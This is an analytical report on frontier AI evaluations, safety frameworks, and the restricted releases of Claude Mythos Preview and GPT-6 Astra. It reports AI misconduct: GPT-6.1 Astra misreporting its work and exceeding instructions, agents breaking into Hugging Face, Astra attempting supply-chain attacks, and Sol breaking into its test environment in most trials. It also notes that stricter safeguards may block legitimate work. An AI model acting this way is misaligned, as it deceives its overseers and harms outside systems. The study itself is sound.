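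### Why dangerous-knowledge tests differ from other safety benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for improvements in general ability that people misrepresent as improvements in safety. The paper examines which safety benchmarks a developer could do better on just by training a stronger model.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most:

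*capability score = sum over all benchmarks of (weight of the benchmark × the model's standardised score)*

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean that the models came in the same order on both, and −100% that the order was reversed.

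| Benchmark | What counts as a safer result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as its accuracy warrants | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
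| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The general-ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA and ETHICS therefore correlated more strongly with general ability than the ability benchmarks typically did with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with general ability.

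A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which would benefit users. But the improvement would have come with the next model anyway, so the developer has not shown that it did anything extra for safety. The figures also come from models available in 2024 and could differ for current ones.

On WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, each correct answer counts against the model's safety. A developer that trains a stronger model will normally get a worse result, and can improve it only by removing the dangerous knowledge or stopping the model from using it. Ren and colleagues therefore considered tests of dangerous knowledge resistant to safety-washing, by which they meant presenting capability gains as safety progress.

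Those tests can still be used for the kind of safety-washing found in the o3 report. A company can get a low score by testing half-heartedly, or get a high score and not specify what score would be too high. The strong negative correlation suggests that the second problem will grow. If dangerous knowledge increases with general ability, each new model will tend to score closer to any fixed threshold, and companies will rely more on explaining why the model has not crossed it.

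### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A company might reasonably leave this explanation to its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these documents in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework was scored on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and two further researchers reviewed the initial scores.

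Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to release a model, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words like "severe" without giving conditions that an outsider could check. A reader can therefore often find out who will make the decision but not what would lead them to block a release.

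Some frameworks also became vaguer. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024, but later changed this to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded those draft thresholds.

The grades measure what companies promise in writing rather than what they do, so a company with careful staff but a short document would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises could score well. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, which had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. I would not read much into the ranking, but the low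 scores on acceptable risk are harder to dismiss because every company received them.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic replaced the highest-graded framework about two months later, in February 2026. The new framework, the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the pledge to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, had "implicitly" required Anthropic to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

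Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that better models were available by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a judgement by RAND, a research institute, that defending model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

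In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months that would assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it was going ahead. It also published safety goals that it described as public but not binding. It kept the ASL-3 protections it had switched on in 2025.

Many critics took this as a broken promise. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders even concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

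Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic. They point out that, from the second version onwards, a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the rewrite changed the company's behaviour less than it changed what the public could expect of it. They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting anything like the Risk Reports.

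They also describe a bad incentive in the old policy. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so the company had a reason not to make that finding. Any company that grades its own tests has a similar incentive to publish reassuring results, and the incentive grows with the harm a bad result would do to the company.

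Removing the pledge reduces this temptation, but it also means a bad result has fewer consequences. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publish a report that describes the risk as unacceptably high for the industry and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise the company would not keep, and I think they are right if the reports are candid. That is difficult to check, since Anthropic mostly assesses itself. It must commission an outside review only when a model is extremely capable and the company has removed significant parts of the published report. Anthropic had also revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, which makes its promises harder for outsiders to track.

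### Alarming results that nobody acts on

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, argues that publishing worrying results and then releasing the model anyway can itself do harm. In the sequence he describes, evaluators report that a new model could scheme or help with an attack, journalists cover the finding, and the company launches on schedule. If nothing terrible follows, opponents of regulation could later point out that evaluators had worried about o1 too.

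Leicht thinks that if evaluators' results show serious present danger, they should publicly demand that the company stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, as he believes was the case for the models of that time, he thinks presenting them dramatically uses up credibility that evaluators will need later. He wants each evaluation to end with a recommendation about release and a statement of whether the result concerns the current model or future ones.

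Leicht's argument is plausible, but he does not measure whether legislators or the public have become less responsive. Companies sometimes act on results, as they did with the safeguards of 2025. Anthropic's disappointment that its thresholds did not produce more agreement about risk fits his account, but governments could also have taken little notice for unrelated political reasons.

His proposed remedy also has drawbacks. An evaluator that recommends release will share the blame if the model does harm, and a company can quote the recommendation in its publicity. Outside evaluators of o3 did part of what he proposes. METR, for example, did not consider its results a sign of significant catastrophic risk, but warned that tests of a finished model can support only limited assurances.

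### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

Outside testing could make reports more trustworthy, but the developer usually decides who can test the model and for how long. METR had 15 days to test o3 and o4-mini, and it used earlier versions of the models. Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

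Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, but get little information about how it works. At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantially more information about it. At the highest level, they have full access to the internals, can fine-tune the model, and get comprehensive information about it. Evaluators mostly get something close to the lowest level, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

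Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or methods for getting past the safeguards, and supervising one takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with methods that auditors use in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements and restricted accounts.

Even with better access, evaluators would still depend on developers, and an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may fear losing access to the next model. None of these studies shows that this fear has changed a published finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if it had. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies 0% on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Making that commitment would burden a company less than a pause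 would.

Leicht adds that evaluators' funding makes them politically vulnerable. Some donors fund both evaluation groups and organisations that campaign to write evaluations into law, so opponents can portray the campaign as self-interested. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses that governments or independent groups would hire. This would separate the evaluators from the campaigners, but whoever hired the evaluators would still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, unless a law required the developer to give access.

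### Whether publishing has made reports better

Critics of OpenAI's o3 report took nearly all their numbers from OpenAI itself. Critics could say much less about Llama 4 because Meta had given them almost nothing to examine. A company might conclude that publishing detailed results only invites complaints. Critics who want more disclosure therefore have some reason to treat a missing report as worse than a poorly argued one.

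Evaluation reports show some signs of improvement. SecureBio published its own assessment of an OpenAI model before release, including comparisons with human specialists, so readers did not have to rely on the developer's summary. OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card includes a test in which the model must find real errors in protocols written by experts, which is closer to laboratory work than most multiple-choice questions are. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic was unusually frank about how unclear its CB-2 judgement had become. These improvements still do not include a statement of what result would have reversed a decision, which was the main omission from the o3 report.

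For known biological weapons, this omission matters less now that both companies apply safeguards as a precaution. It still matters for new weapons, because when Anthropic judges that a very capable model does not quite reach CB-2, it is again asking outsiders to accept that judgment.

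## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted release and publicity

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about fifty organisations so they could repair their systems before anyone else had a model as capable. Nine weeks later it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with the most dangerous uses blocked.

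In the biology cases of 2025, test results led companies to add safeguards to models that they then released. With Claude Mythos Preview, the results led Anthropic to withhold a finished model from general release, at least for a while. The announcement also presented the model as extraordinary, and critics called it marketing.

### The results and the decision

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that within a few weeks the model found thousands of serious zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

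An attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to do something harmful. Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) cites an experiment on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

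Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Anthropic said that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers.

The best independent evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours for this. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

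The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did better, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10.

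Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. They included launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

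That post also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Claude passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This may be how Anthropic reconciled the release with its earlier statement, since having a weaker model answer both defenders and attackers avoids much of the difficulty of telling them apart. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

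Without the cyber results, Anthropic would probably have sold Mythos Preview as it had sold Opus 4.6. Cost may also have played a part. Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. If Mythos Preview was expensive to run, a narrow release would have been easier to accept. But the test results are the better explanation, because cost doesn't explain why Anthropic gave so much free use to people who repair software, or why it blocked cyber questions in the cheaper Fable 5.

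### How many flaws people fixed

A restricted release protects people only if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. But these are mostly counts of flaws found, not fixed. Mozilla's figure is more useful because it includes fixes. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

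The record is clearest for open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and outside security firms checked many of the results before anyone reported them. Of 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical in severity, 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% deserved the rating.

Repair went much more slowly. The May figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as recorded by Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security. The November figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

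| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The two rows are not perfectly comparable. The November count covers flaws found by any Claude model, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company had by then removed many duplicates. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true number of patches is probably higher, though a patch protects only the users who install it.

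In May Anthropic could reasonably say it was too early to judge, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation was less convincing by November, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, well over half of those early reports would still lack a known fix more than five months later.

A shortage of people slowed patching. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were faster. Customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product that Anthropic launched around the start of May, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Opus 4.7 was on general sale, so these repairs did not require access to Mythos Preview. The flaws may have been easier or less serious, but many organisations were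 clearly short of staff time, and a better model for finding flaws does little about that.

### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the Glasswing announcement. It went to paying users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 With Expanded Agentic Capabilities*. In tests before release, it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. By the UK institute's later report, it had finished in 3 of 10, the same as the version of Mythos Preview that had made news two weeks earlier. The newer Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, but with only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck.

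On this test, Anthropic's lead over a product people could buy lasted about two weeks. Many partners had a somewhat longer lead because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

Mythos Preview had lost its lead on the simulated network, but it may have kept some lead over GPT-5.5 in writing exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card that it ran the model for days on widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. The model found promising flaws but never produced a complete working exploit of critical severity, so OpenAI rated it High on cybersecurity rather than Critical, the top level in its framework. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had exploited flaws in every major browser. However, the two companies ran different tests, and OpenAI had a reason to prefer the lower rating, which carries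 lighter obligations.

Ordinary subscribers also didn't get everything GPT-5.5 could do. OpenAI had given the UK institute a version with fewer refusals as well as the one it planned to launch, so the institute's result shows what the model was able to do, and a subscriber might not have got the same help. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

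| Version | Who could use it | What it would do with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General users | Refuse to write an exploit, but offer help with detecting and fixing the flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Defenders whose identity OpenAI had checked | Write an exploit for testing, but refuse to run it against a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group protecting critical infrastructure, from 7 May | Test the exploit against a live system, for authorised work |

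To protect the public, Anthropic kept its whole model from most people for nine weeks, while OpenAI sold its model widely and relied on filters. Anthropic's restriction protected the public less if attackers could bypass OpenAI's filters. If they couldn't, the head start from the restriction lasted until someone released a comparable model without filters.

Restricted release can limit access to these capabilities only until open-weight models, which have no lasting filters, catch up. The AI Security Institute found that an open-weight model trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step. In June,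 Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

The head start was therefore probably between two weeks and seven months, depending on which skill matters and how well OpenAI's filters worked. In that time defenders fixed several hundred open-source flaws, 271 in Firefox, and an unknown but probably larger number in the partners' own products. Attackers would have found only some of these, and defenders with public models would have found others anyway, so the head start helped, but much less than one would expect from the headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws.

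### The case that it was marketing

Schneier, a well-known writer on security, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He thought journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims so uncritically that people now believed Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, which he said was untrue. He also found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details.

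VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, tried to check the details but could verify few of them. Anthropic had published a ledger of its findings, but most entries were only a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets readers confirm later that nobody has altered the description. Nearly three weeks after the launch, the dashboard showed only 27 fixed flaws in detail, although Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories. One of the few flaws that Anthropic had publicly credited to Mythos was missing.

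This had partly improved by November, when the dashboard listed the missing flaw and many others that outsiders could look up. Anthropic also had a good reason for the secrecy, since a full list of unpatched flaws would help criminals. But a company that was exaggerating could give the same reason, and in April no outsider could have told from the announcement alone whether Anthropic was doing so.

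Willison, a software developer, granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz, but he still thought the caution was warranted. He looked up the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted two software maintainers on AI-written bug reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, said the reports had suddenly gone from laughable to good about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on them.

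These replies answer only half of Schneier's complaint. Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg were describing AI reports in general, before Mythos Preview was announced, so their evidence suggests other models were already finding real flaws. That supports the claim that the danger was real but makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional. The UK institute's results are better evidence that the model was ahead in April, at least at attacking networks. By late May, when Anthropic published the update Schneier was criticising, GPT-5.5 was on sale and the institute rated it the strongest model on its shorter cyber tasks, though within the margin of error. Schneier seems to have been wrong if he meant that Mythos Preview was never ahead, but closer to right if he meant that it was no longer unique.

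An honest warning can also help sell a product, so Anthropic's sincerity matters less than people on either side tend to assume. Leicht made this point about evaluations before Mythos existed. Developers can amplify alarming findings by choosing which results to feature in their reports and who gets to test the model. The press rewards them for this, because frightening behavior makes nearly as good a headline when it occurs 1% of the time as when it occurs half the time.

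The April announcement fits his description closely. It attributed the model's cyber skill to its strength in coding and reasoning, then reported that the model had the highest scores of any on various coding tests, so the warning also served as a product comparison. The announcement also argued that the new capabilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Governments could take that as a reason to speed up AI development.

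Anthropic's warning was still generating publicity in June. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) reported the launch of Fable 5 for Fortune, with a photo caption noting that Anthropic had first judged the model too dangerous to release. Bloomberg also mentioned the warning in its opening sentence.

### Whether the publicity changed what anyone did

It is easy to show that Claude Mythos Preview attracted attention, but harder to show that the attention changed how anyone built, bought or regulated AI. Shevlane and colleagues' worry about competitive pressure depends on such changes.

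OpenAI had a nearly finished version of GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, since SecureBio tested two pre-release versions between 2 and 9 April. The announcement might have moved the launch of GPT-5.5 by some days, but it can't have caused OpenAI to build the model.

Glasswing is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's restricted model. On 30 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5.5-Cyber, "a frontier cybersecurity model", would go to "critical cyber defenders" within days, as Neowin (2026) reports. The announcement came three weeks after Glasswing and resembled it. A week later OpenAI explained that the first version was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and had mainly been trained to refuse less. Describing a rather modest change so grandly suggests that OpenAI saw some value in having a restricted cyber model of its own. Yet OpenAI had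 been treating its models as High on cybersecurity since GPT-5.3-Codex, two versions earlier, so it had its own reasons to limit access. If Glasswing did influence OpenAI, that was partly good, because more defenders got help.

The effect on customer demand is harder to judge. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Glasswing had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by June, but Anthropic chose them and gave them free use of the model, so the growth is weak evidence of demand. Anthropic says the project also prompted many other organisations to scan their code with models already on sale, a service it sells through Claude Security. The warning could plausibly have brought in new business this way, though the claim comes from Anthropic, which profits from those sales.

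It would be a mistake to credit the announcement with Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, which was under way before April. The public could not buy Mythos Preview, and the models it could buy were improving at the same time. Most importantly, customers pay for the same skill that produced the alarming cyber results. A company that writes software faster with Claude will spend more on Claude whether or not it has read about those results, such as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Investors, too, could respond to the better product as well as to the famous warning about it.

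One could try to separate these effects by comparing sales to customers who had followed the announcement with sales to similar customers who hadn't, or by checking whether growth in the nine weeks before Fable 5 exceeded its earlier trend. New models such as Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would complicate even the second comparison. A chart of revenue with a line drawn at 7 April would not show what caused any change.

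Governments paid attention. The British institute tested the model and used the results to urge organisations to improve their security. Anthropic discussed the model with American officials, and a US executive order followed in June 2026. Anthropic later reported that the US government had used an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Anthropic's April warnings about national security contributed to that directive, the publicity cost the company sales as well as winning them.

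### METR's time horizon as a measure of progress

An evaluation can also become an advertisement without the developer's help. METR works on the risks of autonomous models, but it is now probably best known for a chart that people use to show how fast AI is improving.

The chart plots each model's time horizon. Evaluators collect tasks of different lengths, measure or estimate how long a human expert needs for each, and see which ones the model completes. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability, such as 50% or 80%. A model with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes should complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the test tasks.

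The measure was useful for thinking about risk because a model that can work alone for a day can do things that a model limited to ten minutes can't. But it also makes a very good measure of progress. It puts every developer's models on one scale, in units anybody understands, and it has grown roughly exponentially:

*time horizon after t months = time horizon now × 2^(t ÷ doubling time in months)*

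The UK institute built a measure for cyber tasks similar to METR's. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. As evidence that this was not a quirk of its own tests, it cited METR's results on software tasks, which imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. The length of task grows nearly threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about sevenfold if it doubles every 4.2 months.

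The institute published these figures to help governments prepare, which is a sensible use. But an investor could read the same curve as a reason to buy, and a rival developer could read it as a reason to work faster, because a time horizon doesn't show when a model becomes dangerous. A test of help with biological weapons measures an ability that nobody wants the public to have, whereas a longer time horizon means a model is more useful as well as more dangerous. A developer whose model sets a record can quote the result as praise from an independent body.

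The measure is also less exact than the smooth curve suggests. The UK institute's version includes only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for them, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. This result shows that the test was too easy for the model, and gives almost no idea of where the model's limit lies. The institute warned prominently about the upper end of the error bar, but people repeat that warning less readily than the phrase "doubling every four months".

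The chart's effect on people's behaviour is uncertain, for the same reason as with Anthropic's revenue. People who invested because AI was improving quickly would have had plenty of other evidence. METR probably made the improvement easier to see and argue about, which may have helped those calling for caution as much as those raising money.

### What selective access did for large firms

Anthropic mostly chose large organisations to receive Mythos Preview first. Johnston (2026), writing for a security company, notes that this raised concerns about who had been left out. The partners could repair their products before competitors could. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks also sell security products, so they gained early experience with a tool that smaller security firms could not buy. The restricted release thus gave an advantage to a developer's chosen customers, whereas the costs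 of complying with testing laws fall on AI developers.

Choosing large firms was better for the public than a lottery would have been, though less fair to the firms. A flaw in Windows or in Amazon's servers exposes many more people than a flaw in a small company's product, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Each extra organisation with access also adds a chance of theft or misuse, and large firms can usually guard a dangerous model better.

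The restricted release had a commercial benefit for Anthropic as well as a protective one. The free credits cost the company less than their listed price, and by using them, engineers at some of the world's richest companies came to depend on a model their employers would later have to pay for.

Anthropic widened access on 6 October, when it opened an enlarged verification programme with three levels. Qualifying security professionals could apply through it to use the company's most capable models with fewer blocks. A small security firm that met the conditions was therefore about six months behind the launch partners. A six-month lead is unlikely to change the industry permanently. It would become a trajectory effect only if developers gave the same firms first access to each new generation of models, with each head start helping those firms get the next one.

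Open-source maintainers fared worst. They received $4 million in donations, compared with up to $100 million in credits for the programme as a whole, and had thousands of new bug reports to deal with.

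## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: how far adverse results held back release

Some critics who want governments to restrict AI development think evaluations achieve very little. They claim that, as far as they know, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything, and that nobody has blocked, delayed or constrained a model before release because of one. They think testing is of little use until a law forbids the release of dangerous models, so evaluators should campaign for such a law instead.

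OpenAI's own tests led it to change its plans for two 2026 models. It delayed parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model was unusually good at hacking. It then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model misreported what it had done and went beyond its instructions. Outside evaluators also tested GPT-6 Astra. Some of their results were worse than OpenAI's, but there is no sign that these results delayed the launch.

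### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them at every level of severity. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its judgement on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days.

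| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
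| 3 September | Began to release Astra |

The capability results caused only some of this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to the need to secure the company's systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Astra played no part in that incident. The capability results did lead OpenAI to stop Astra work that fell short of the new requirements and to monitor all use of Astra with tools, where it had previously required this only for training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

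The Next Web (2026) also reports that Astra's cyber capability delayed its release. Outsiders can't calculate the exact delay without the original launch date, but only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the launch, so the capability finding delayed the release by four weeks at most. The delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI was still testing the model in early August and was unlikely to have launched it the next day.

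### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the company had not yet specified them.

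Whether OpenAI kept this promise depends partly on when the rule took effect. If it took effect on 1 September, when OpenAI declared Astra Critical, OpenAI complied, because it described its safeguards in the same announcement. But in 2025 OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High only because it could not rule that level out. By the same reasoning, the Critical rule took effect on 7 August, and OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had a standard. Instead, it stopped the work that failed its new requirements and continued the rest.

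OpenAI wrote the new requirements, judged that Astra met them and launched the model, all within four weeks. It could argue that these requirements were the standard, which is a fair but generous reading of the rule. A rule that can be satisfied this way doesn't constrain a company much, and an outsider who thought the safeguards inadequate would have no agreed standard to cite.

The evidence for rating Astra Critical was stronger than the evidence for rating o3 below High. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

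OpenAI also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system under the supervision of experts, who could check its findings but not suggest ideas. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model got through the browser's protections in 29 hours. The tested version turned out to lack some of the usual defences, so Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

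An outside test could have supported a lower rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security lab Irregular, reports that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although success on the lab's easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, to 63% with Astra. The Critical threshold also refers to "many" hardened systems, while the expert trials covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had some grounds to argue that Astra was still only High, but it did not do so.

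### What the Critical rating changed for users

OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The version they received reviewed code and helped patch it but refused more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw. Only a small group of testers could use the strongest cyber functions at first. OpenAI planned to give defenders access to more of these functions through Daybreak, its access programme for security work.

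Without the August results, OpenAI would probably have launched Astra under an improved version of the cyber safeguards it already used for models at the High level. The Critical rating led it to adopt stricter ones. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Requests that Astra did not refuse still had to pass further filters.

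OpenAI warned that the stricter safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

### What outside evaluators found

Limits on users do little to stop a model from attacking systems without being asked. OpenAI tested for this by giving its models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol, without its production safeguards, took that chance in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

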